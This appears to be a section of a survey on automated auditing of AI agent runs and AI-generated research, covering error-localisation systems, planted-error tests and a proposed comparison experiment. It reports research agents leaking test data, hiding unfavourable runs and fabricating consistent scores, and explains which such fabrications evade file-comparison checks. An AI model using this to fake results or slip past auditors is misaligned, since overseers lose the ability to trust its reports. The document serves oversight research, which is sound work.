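A ledger can expose error C because each entry gives the position of its list, so a program can go back and open both lists. An auditing model can also go back, so the first pass only has to show where to look, and a second pass reads the original text there. Three systems from 2026 use versions of this idea, but they look for the step where a failed agent run went wrong rather than audit research.

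### Folding text away and reopening it

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) presents a system for diagnosing failed runs of coding agents. The system has to identify the earliest decisive error, which is the first step where a correct action, without changing any earlier step, would have let the run succeed.

Each step contains the agent's reasoning, its action and an observation, which is the text that a tool returned. Observations make up about 75% of the text in these runs, and most of them, such as long directory listings, have no bearing on the failure. The system works as follows:

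1. A program checks every observation. It keeps those that contain a code change or a word such as "error", "fail" or "exception", and replaces the others with a marker that says the text is folded. The agent's reasoning and actions stay in view.
2. A model reads the failed test and its error message, and suggests which phase of the work probably went wrong.
3. An investigating agent reads the folded run along with this suggestion. It can reopen any observation by its step number before it names a step and explains its choice.

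The test data are 102 failed runs, which average 52 steps and roughly 72,000 tokens. Two annotators marked the decisive step in each run, and a third person settled their disagreements. They then corrected the marked step in 30 runs and let the agent continue from there. All 30 succeeded, which is good evidence that the labels are sound.

The table shows how often each method found the marked step, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no reference solution.

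| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole run | 24.5% | 52.0% |
| Reading step by step | 22.6% | 44.1% |
| Halving the run repeatedly | 11.8% | 39.2% |
| One reading with a list of error types, then a choice | 30.4% | 50.0% |
| Comparison with other runs of the same task | 30.4% | 52.0% |
| TrajAudit | 52.0% | 65.7% |

On average, the program folded the observations of 94.6% of steps, and the agent reopened a fifth of those, so about three quarters of all steps stayed folded to the end. When Wang and colleagues removed the folding, accuracy fell to 38.2%, but token use also fell, from 138,000 per run to 86,000. Folding uses more tokens here because the agent needs several rounds of reopening, and the text it has already read adds up. The benefit of folding is that the model has less irrelevant text in front of it.

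The keyword rule would need changes for an experiment record. It would probably keep the failed load of error B in view, but it would fold both file lists of error C. It would also keep far too much, because any training log that prints a metric such as "validation error" would stay open. A better rule for experiments might keep each run's settings, its final scores, and the first lines of every file list.

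### Rereading around disputed steps

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,243 failed runs of agents that answer questions by searching the web. The runs average 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 are tool output. The auditor has to name the critical step, choose one of six root causes, and write instructions for repairing the run.

Three model calls first audit the same run in parallel, each with a different procedure:

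- The holistic audit looks for the fault in whatever way it likes.
- The backward audit lists the conditions in the user's question and finds those that the evidence never supported. It traces each one back to the decision where the agent committed itself without checking.
- The forward audit writes a minimal plan for answering the question, then follows the run in order until it reaches the decision that established the failure.

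A program then tabulates the disagreements and copies the original messages around each proposed step and the final answer. It also makes an outline with a short preview of every decision. An adjudicator, which is another call to the same model, receives this material along with the three reports and the complete run. It must cite messages to support its verdict, and it may accept one report over the other two.

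The next table gives the results with GPT-5.5. The costs come from a sample of 100 runs.

| Method | Exact step | Step, cause and repair all acceptable | Input tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 38.3% | 26.6% | 68,900 | 39 |
| Reading step by step | 31.3% | 21.5% | 858,800 | 326 |
| Halving the run repeatedly | 39.0% | 24.5% | 203,300 | 133 |
| Checking against generated constraints | 36.9% | 17.7% | 79,700 | 95 |
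| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 32.3% | 275,600 | 214 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, SearchAuditor also found the exact step more often than the best alternative, by four to five points.

Liang and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 300 runs, where the full version found the exact step 49.0% of the time. Three copies of the holistic audit, at the same cost, reached 46.0%, and replacing the adjudicator with a fixed voting rule gave 44.3%. Removing the outline and the copied passages gave 44.7%, even though the adjudicator still had the whole run, so seeing the disputed passages again seems to help a model that already has the text. Each variant found the exact step in only 9 to 14 fewer runs than the full version, and some of that difference could be chance.

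The labels are weaker than those for TrajAudit, because a single annotator labelled each run after Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested where to look. Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the labels. They took 213 failed runs of the model Kimi K2.6 on new questions, restarted each from the step that SearchAuditor had named, and gave the agent the repair instructions. This fixed 37 runs, compared with 20 when the agent started from scratch and 12 when it restarted from the same step with only a general hint to reconsider.

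SearchAuditor is only partly designed for long records, since all three audits and the adjudicator read the complete run. For a record of 400,000 tokens, the adjudicator would probably have to work from the outline and the copied passages alone, a setup Liang and colleagues didn't test.

### Two quotations for every finding

In *TrajDebug*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) place more weight on evidence. Their system works in four stages:

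1. A model writes three versions of every step, of up to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. Its instructions are to copy names, numbers, dates, file paths and error messages exactly, even in the shortest version.
2. A detector checks each step. It sees that step and its neighbours in more detail, and distant steps only in the shortest version. For every error it must quote two passages, the wrong statement or action and the text that it conflicts with. The second passage can come from the task instructions, an earlier step or the same step. If the detector can't quote both, it has to drop the finding.
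3. A model groups the findings that concern the same conflict. It then decides whether the agent later corrected the error and whether the error left a mark on the outcome.
4. A final call chooses the decisive error from those that left a mark.

One of TrajDebug's examples shows how far apart the two passages can be. A customer asked an airline's agent to change a booking within a budget of $200. The agent's standing instructions said that all flights in a booking must be in the same cabin class. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, and a long series of failed payments followed. TrajDebug grouped 15 findings into nine errors, kept four as candidates, and correctly chose step 25. The failed payments were much easier to notice, but they happened only because the agent was trying to do something the rules didn't allow.

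Qi and colleagues tested the system on 869 failed runs from seven datasets. With an open Qwen model, it found the exact step in 34.1% of cases on average, compared with 25.7% when the same model answered a single prompt. The best single-prompt result was 31.3%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the longest runs, which were software tasks of about 120 steps, the Qwen model's score rose from 17.4% to 24.4%, or from 15 to 21 of 86 runs.

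They then removed one part at a time and averaged the scores on two of the datasets.

| Version | Exact step |
|---|---|
| Full system | 38.6% |
| Truncated text instead of the three versions | 17.6% |
| Without the detection of individual errors | 33.6% |
| Without the judgment on whether errors were corrected | 31.3% |
| Single prompt | 30.1% |

With truncated text, the later stages did worse than a single prompt, so an elaborate procedure can make results worse when evidence is missing. The comparison doesn't show whether the short versions are as good as the full text. It also doesn't show how much the two-quotation rule contributes, because Qi and colleagues removed the whole detection stage rather than just the rule.

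The rule suits cross-window errors well. For error D, the auditor would quote the paper's statement that there were no other runs and a log line from a fourth run. A person can check such a finding in a minute. But some errors have no second passage to quote. If a paper leaves out a warning it should have given, the auditor can quote the evidence for the warning but has to search the whole paper to confirm it's missing.

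TrajDebug's use of the rule also has a weakness, because the detector receives distant steps only in versions written by another model. That model must copy numbers and names exactly but may reword the prose around them, so a "verbatim" quotation might not appear in the original. In an audit, software should look up both quotations in the raw record, and a model should read the text around each before confirming the finding.

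### When the second pass knows where to look

All three systems give the model a short view of at least some of the run and more detailed text at the points that matter. TrajDebug requires two quotations as evidence, SearchAuditor requires cited messages, and TrajAudit requires only an explanation.

Rereading lets the manager look up a detail after another window makes it relevant, which one-way reports don't allow. Suppose the worker on window 13 reports a training set of 500 examples, but the plan called for more. The manager can open the end of window 12 and find the failed load of error B, even if the worker on window 12 never mentioned it.

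The manager still needs a reason to reopen a folded step, and both lists in error C would seem ordinary in any outline. An agent that reopened a fifth of the folded steps at random would open both lists about 4% of the time. A standing instruction to compare every experiment's training and test data would help much more, but somebody has to think of it in advance.

TrajAudit has the same weakness. Depending on the model, it found the decisive error 54 to 57% of the time when the error came in the middle of a run, but only 19 to 26% of the time when it came in the first fifth. Of the wrong answers, 81% named a step that was too late, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. A bad plan produces no error message, so the agent tends to notice it only when its consequences appear.

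A hint can also mislead. TrajAudit scored 49.0% when it had a correct solution to compare with and 52.0% when it didn't, a difference of only three runs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the solution led TrajAudit to focus on the code changes rather than on earlier planning mistakes.

An auditor can find out which stage is failing by planting errors in the record and logging which passages the second pass opens. If it never opened the passages with the planted errors, the short view needs to include more information. If it opened them but missed the errors, the second pass needs a better model or better instructions.

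### What rereading costs

The amount of rereading depends mainly on how many leads the first pass produces. If the manager in the invented audit follows ten leads and opens two windows for each, it reads 320,000 tokens on top of the first pass. The whole audit then takes about 1.8 times as much reading as a single pass, or 4.2 times as much with 40 leads. Reading every pair of windows together would take 24 times as much as a single pass.

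Measured usage is in the same range. TrajAudit used about 1.9 times the length of the average run, and SearchAuditor used four times as many input tokens as a single reading with GPT-5.5.

TrajDebug's detector rereads the earlier history at every step, so its token use grows quickly on long runs. If the short version of each earlier step takes 600 characters, or about 150 tokens, the detector reads roughly a million tokens of history over a 120-step run. A run twice as long would require four times as many, the same growth as when an auditor compares every pair of windows.

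### Searching the record with code

An agent that can write code can search the raw record instead of opening passages one at a time. *CodeTracer* (2026), which traces errors in the runs of coding agents, puts an outline of the run in the agent's prompt and leaves the full steps in a file on disk, which the agent searches with shell commands. If a command returns 10,000 characters or more, the agent gets a shortened output and a message to try a narrower command. An auditor with this access could search the whole record for a file name from the test list, which is much quicker than reopening steps by number.

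*Recursive Language Models* takes the idea further by storing the text as a variable in a programming environment. At first, the model sees little more than the text's length and opening. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, and calls another model on the pieces, in a loop if necessary. The table shows results for GPT-5 on two tasks that use nearly all of a text. In the second, the answer depends on pairs of entries.

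| Method | Combining facts, 131,000 tokens | Comparing pairs, 32,000 tokens | Average cost of a pairs question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 44.0 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Repeated summarising | 46.0 | 0.1 | $0.13 |
| Code without calls to other models | 36.0 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Code with one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Code with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

Summarising did not help with the pairs task, while code that called other models solved much of it for two to three times the price of one reading. However, the task had only 20 questions, and each specified which pairs to look for, which an auditor would have to work out itself.

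*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that the method can also make redundant calls, break output formats, cause long delays and use a very large number of tokens. An auditor should therefore cap the number of calls.

An agent that chooses what to read may also leave files unopened, as Smyth and colleagues found. An ordinary map step run first ensures that a model receives every window at least once, and a log of the passages the agent then opens shows what the second pass covered.

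Queen and colleagues apply this kind of access to research. Their system saves a report for each piece of work and a copy of any code. An audit agent can open any of these, repeat an analysis, or continue from an earlier state. In one project, audit agents found that the research agent had gained access to the test set while developing a model. The researchers found the round where this happened, returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access, and redid the affected work.

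### From a known failure to an open audit

TrajAudit, SearchAuditor and TrajDebug are all given runs known to have failed, and each looks for one decisive step. Their test data fit that task. Wang and colleagues began with 500 runs and kept only clear cases with exactly one failing test. Liang and colleagues discarded runs in which several errors mattered equally or the decisive evidence was missing from the record. But a research record may contain no serious errors or several, such as the four in the invented record.

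A system that must always name a faulty step would name one even in a record that has none. The main tests included only failed runs, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate. A research auditor has to decide whether anything is wrong before it looks for a cause, and accuracy on failed runs is little evidence of how well it would do that.

The number of harmless errors makes this decision difficult. Annotators in a study by Qi and colleagues found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Of the 331 that were not decisive, the agent later repaired 205, and another 22 had no further effect. Sound records presumably contain repaired errors too, so an auditor that reported every pair of conflicting quotations would raise many false alarms. People also find these judgments hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the annotators was 0.54 on whether a step was wrong and only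 0.38 on what became of the error.

TrajDebug sets aside errors that didn't affect the outcome. A research auditor could check whether an error changed a claim in the paper. It can't rely on visible failure, because a run with error D ends with a finished paper and good results.

An open audit also lacks the hint that a failed test provides. Without that hint, TrajAudit's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.3%, only a little above the best alternative. The most obvious substitute is the set of claims in the paper being audited. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a two-stage check that compares such claims with the code. Some discrepancies can be found without running the code, as when a paper names a dataset but the code generates artificial data or uses a small subset, which is close to error B. Others appear only when the code runs and performs far worse than the paper claims.

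The verdict also depends on how strict the auditor is. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge assess a sample of papers written by AI agents. It ranked the agents' vendors in the same order as the benchmark's official judge but passed twice as many papers.

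## Tests on AI-generated research

Most of the evidence so far comes from question answering, software tasks and failed agent runs. A few studies have tested auditors on AI-generated research, with the code and results attached. These studies show which faults an auditor can find only by comparing files, and how often auditors find them, but they did not vary how the record was split.

### What logs and code add to the paper

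Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit projects produced by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half of them with the fault. The model received the task description and paper, either alone or with the code and execution logs. They put everything into a single prompt, along with the name of one fault and four rules for spotting it, and asked for a yes or no with evidence.

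| Fault | Recall, paper alone | Recall with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, close to chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74.0%.

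Post-hoc selection is the fault behind error D, and an auditor can detect it only by comparing all the runs. The prompt for this fault listed every configuration the system had tried, each followed by its log, but recall was still the lowest of the four faults, at 67%. With 100 faulty cases per fault, the gap between this and the 76% for misuse of metrics could be due to chance, but the gaps to the other two faults probably aren't.

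The need to compare runs may not be the only reason. Luo and colleagues planted some of the other faults by hand, including metric misuse and data leakage, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. The published prompt for post-hoc selection also ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, which looks like a copying mistake. If the model received that wording, it may have missed some cases of post-hoc selection.

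Even so, the logs made a large difference here. Recall more than doubled while the false-alarm rate barely moved.

The 30% false-alarm rate applies to one question about one fault. Checking a project for all four faults requires four questions. If the false alarms are independent, about 77% of sound projects would receive at least one flag.

All the projects used the same invented task of classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues didn't compare this single prompt with an audit in windows, so their results don't show whether splitting would have helped.

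### Dividing the material by claim

The system in *Beyond the Text*, called ReAgent, divides the work by claim instead of by length:

1. A model turns each claim in the paper into a form that lists the components, dataset, metric, settings and reported result, with the claim's place in the paper.
2. It reads the project's overview, configuration files and main scripts, then only the parts of the code that bear on the claims.
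3. It links each claim to the code that should support it, and notes anything missing or different.
4. Other agents run the experiments behind the claims and compare the output with the reported numbers. They may repair file paths or software versions but not change the method.

This resembles a ledger whose entries are the paper's claims, each checked against the code. It can miss a fault that no claim points to, which could easily happen with error C.

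The test material came from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI models. The researchers started with 188 of its projects and discarded 92, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Three Claude models flagged possible inconsistencies in the remaining 96 projects, and three people checked each one. They also inspected the projects in which the models had found nothing. Twenty-eight projects had at least one inconsistency that was visible without running the code.

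The table shows how three methods did at finding those 28, all using GPT-5.4. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Inconsistent projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 |
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 |

The adapted detector flagged nearly everything, so its perfect recall is uninformative. It combines several questions that each have a high false-alarm rate, so this result is roughly what one would expect, although the detector was also doing a task it wasn't designed for. Codex had the same paper and files as ReAgent and could read them in any order, but it flagged over two thirds of the sound projects, compared with 24% for ReAgent.

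ReAgent differs from Codex in its forms, its reading order and its instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from dividing the work by claim.

Detecting nearly all the faults in this test requires comparing the paper with the code. The most common were an algorithm that differed substantially from its description (10 cases), data leakage (7), settings that didn't match the paper (4) and methods missing from the code (4). *Beyond the Text* reports recall for all of these together, so it isn't clear which were hardest to find. None of its categories specifically covers undisclosed runs, and a paper with error D could pass if its code matched its description.

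### Human reviewers with the whole archive

People may not find these faults reliably either. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 AI research papers in 417 hours. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. Each reviewer had a checklist of eight kinds of integrity failure and access to the paper's code, logs and raw output, which nobody had divided up for them.

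Reviewers recorded a formal violation in 47 reviews of 39 papers. Many more reviews mentioned a problem without calling it a violation. The next table shows the four kinds of failure that most clearly require comparing passages or files to detect. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the reviews' text into these categories.

| Failure | What the reviewer compares | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews with a formal violation |
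|---|---|---|---|
| Biased design, such as hidden runs or hand-picked seeds | The paper and the logs of all runs | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictory numbers | Different parts of the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | The paper, the code and earlier literature | 22 | 20 |
| Results that the logs contradict or don't contain | The paper and the logs | 21 | 16 |

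Tang and colleagues conclude that reviewers reliably caught the most serious failures. Their data can't establish this because nobody planted errors in the papers, so nobody knows how many the reviewers missed.

The low overlap between reviewers suggests that they missed or disagreed about many problems. The 47 violations in 282 reviews fell on 39 papers, compared with about 23 expected under perfect agreement and about 42 under no agreement beyond chance. This calculation assumes that violations were equally common in papers with one, two and three reviews, and some reviewers may have seen the same problem but judged it differently. Still, a single person's audit would be a poor answer key for testing an automated auditor.

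### Comparisons across many rows

Dong tested material small enough to fit easily in one call, so splitting did not affect the results. Each item in the study of faulty data was a table of 120 rows with a description of its columns. The model read every table four times, and a flag in any one reading counted.

The model flagged none of the 20 tables that contained duplicated rows, and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the values to be predicted among 30% of the rows. The rule-based validator was designed to find duplicates but had no rule for shuffled values.

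The model did better when the evidence was close together. The validator missed 28 tables with mixed units or swapped columns, and the model found the fault in 18 of them. It found one fault because the same row listed three atoms' radii as spanning 135 picometres and averaging 1.6, which is impossible.

If a model misses duplicates within 120 rows, it could easily miss the 40 shared names of error C, even when both lists are in one call. This is another reason to leave that comparison to a program.

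### False results that agree with one another

For a study of reported results, Dong prepared 74 sound items, each consisting of a short program, its inputs, a script to run it, the log, a results file and a one-paragraph report, and then made one faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the files disagreed. For example, a report gave a number with two digits swapped, or a results file contained a value from a different test. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the report, so comparing those three files could not reveal the error. The number was either a thousand times too large or 5% off.

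The program that traced each number to its source missed all 25 of these consistent errors, because every number did match its source.

Overlap, paired windows, handoff notes and ledgers have the same limit. They can show that two statements conflict, but they can't catch a score that an agent invents and copies into every file, because the files all agree.

A model can sometimes get around this by working out the answer itself. Of the model auditor's 23 flags on the consistent errors, 21 had a sound reason. In one item, it calculated from the code that the difference between two probability distributions was 1, while the report gave 1,000. The other two flags were based on wrong calculations.

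This method depends on the program being short. A model can work through a formula with a few inputs, but it can't work out by hand what accuracy a neural network reaches after hours of training. It might still detect an implausible score or a script that prints a fixed number without computing anything.

Recalculating also causes false alarms. The model flagged 12 of the 74 items that were meant to be sound. Four were false alarms, in which it had miscalculated or objected to a syntax error that wasn't there. The other eight contained mistakes Dong had made when preparing them, such as a wrong unit label.

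### What rerunning the code adds

Rerunning the code produces evidence that the record doesn't contain. In Dong's study, it exposed 70 of the 74 faulty results, including nearly all the consistent ones. The four it missed had values so close to zero that the change fell within the permitted rounding difference.

Rerunning also finds errors that human checks overlook. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that regenerates the tables of software-engineering papers from their published code. The system found 20 mismatches in 13 papers, 57% of those studied. All 13 had earned a badge from conference reviewers who had examined their code and data. Most mismatches don't mean that the research was wrong. In nine, the public files differed from those the researchers had used, and in another nine, someone had copied or rounded a number incorrectly. Only two came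 from mistakes in the code or data.

Auditors often can't rerun an experiment. *Beyond the Text* excluded 79 projects from its test because of missing data and models, and ReAgent could run 76% of the rest. In one project, the file that should have held a trained model was a web page. ReAgent could run only the final evaluation and obtained 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. It avoided a false accusation by recording the check as blocked rather than counting the difference as an error.

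A successful rerun doesn't show that the paper is accurate either. Of the 96 projects, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but in eight of those the code didn't do what the paper described. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) accordingly counts mismatches as fabrication both between the described method and the code and between the reported results and those obtained by running the code.

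In the invented record, rerunning the agent's scripts with the same files and seeds could leave all four errors in place:

- The script with error A would again print training accuracy as test accuracy.
- If the data file in error B still failed to load, the script would again fall back on 500 examples.
- The 40 shared files of error C would still be in both lists.
- The three runs in the paper would give the same good scores, and the other 21 runs of error D would stay out of sight.

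To expose such errors, the auditor has to change something, such as repairing the failed load or choosing new seeds. Suppose the 24 runs differ only in their seeds and average 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best three would average about 81.6%, while three new runs would average about 80%, give or take 0.6 points. A drop of that size would make the auditor suspicious, though it wouldn't reveal how many runs the agent had left out.

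A rerun is a poor test for error C. If the classifier correctly labels 80% of ordinary files and all 40 leaked ones, the leak raises its accuracy by only 0.4 points. Retraining without the leaked files might show no clear difference.

### No direct comparison so far

No published study appears to compare a whole reading, independent windows, a chain and a ledger on the same research records. The MALT experiment compared windows with a whole reading but tested for deliberate underperformance. The systems that diagnose failed agent runs start from runs already known to have failed.

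Queen and colleagues ran a closely related test, in which the same auditor received different kinds of records. Answering this question requires comparing different auditors on the same record.

*RIDAR* (2026) combines several of the methods. An analyst model receives a running research agent's work in windows of one or more turns and creates an entry with a permanent identifier for every experiment, plan, claim and external source. When it asks to finish, it is told to read the full trace in order, prioritizing anything its earlier findings didn't cover. It is also told to judge each experiment by the purpose the agent stated at the start, not by later descriptions, which is good advice for detecting post-hoc selection. But a score for the combined system wouldn't show which part found the errors: the windows, the entries or the final reading.

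### An experiment that could decide it

A fair comparison would use the same model, the same list of faults and the same number of tokens for each method. Reading more can raise recall by itself. When Dong's auditor checked short general-purpose programs, recall rose from 10.7% with one reading to 30.0% with eight. The table shows how four methods could each use about 1.2 million tokens on a 400,000-token record, and what the results might look like if the arguments about information loss are right.

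| Method | Use of the tokens | Likely effect of distance on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Three separate readings | Little change, if total length is what causes the misses |
| Independent windows | Three passes with the cuts in different places | A sharp drop once the distance exceeds the window size |
| Chain | Two forward passes and one backward | A gradual fall as the number of handoffs grows |
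| Ledger | One pass, then queries and rereading | Little change for facts that have a field, and low recall for the rest |

The testers would plant one error in each record and vary the distance between its two facts, for example 1,000, 8,000, 32,000, 128,000 and 320,000 tokens. They should vary the distance by moving unrelated runs into or out of the gap, not by adding text, so that the error and the record's length stay the same. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar plan for a study with human auditors, in which each record has one fault and the design balances fault type and position across conditions.

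If testers plant an error by changing a number in the code but forget to update the log, they create a second, easier clue. Before the main test, workers could read each affected window on its own, with and without the planted error. If the error makes any single window look more suspicious, it isn't a true cross-window error, and the testers should repair or discard it.

The people who plant the errors shouldn't know which fields the ledger has. Otherwise they may choose errors that fit those fields, and the ledger will do better than it would on unexpected errors. The designers should also finalize the form before anyone creates the test records, as Dong did with the data validator. The test should include some natural errors too. Dong cites a study of statistical workflows in which model reviewers almost always found the planted errors but also flagged 17 to 50% of the correct scripts.

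An audit should get credit only if it identifies the planted error. In one of Dong's experiments, a single reading produced findings on 9 of 110 defective programs, and only five to seven of those findings described the actual fault. Queen and colleagues score audits without using another model as a judge. Their auditor labels each numbered claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and a script compares the labels with the list of altered claims. This works for any planted error that makes a claim in the paper false. For other errors, the script could check whether the audit cites both relevant passages.

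The same records without planted errors would serve as the sound ones. Someone should read every flag on them, since eight of the 12 flags on Dong's supposedly sound results were justified. Each method should give a suspicion score instead of only a yes or no. The testers could then set each method's threshold on separate records so that all four flag, say, 10% of the sound ones. Without this step, the method that flags the most records could appear to have the best recall.

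The test would need about 150 planted errors per method at each distance to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% recall. It would need fewer if the methods tend to succeed on the same records. Each of the 150 base records would have one unaltered version and five altered versions, one per distance, so each method would perform 900 audits. All four methods together would use about 4.3 billion tokens, about a fifth of the 21.6 billion that FARS used to produce its 166 papers. The public FARS archive could supply some of the records, but the testers would have to screen them first because reviewers recorded violations in 39 of the 140 papers they read.
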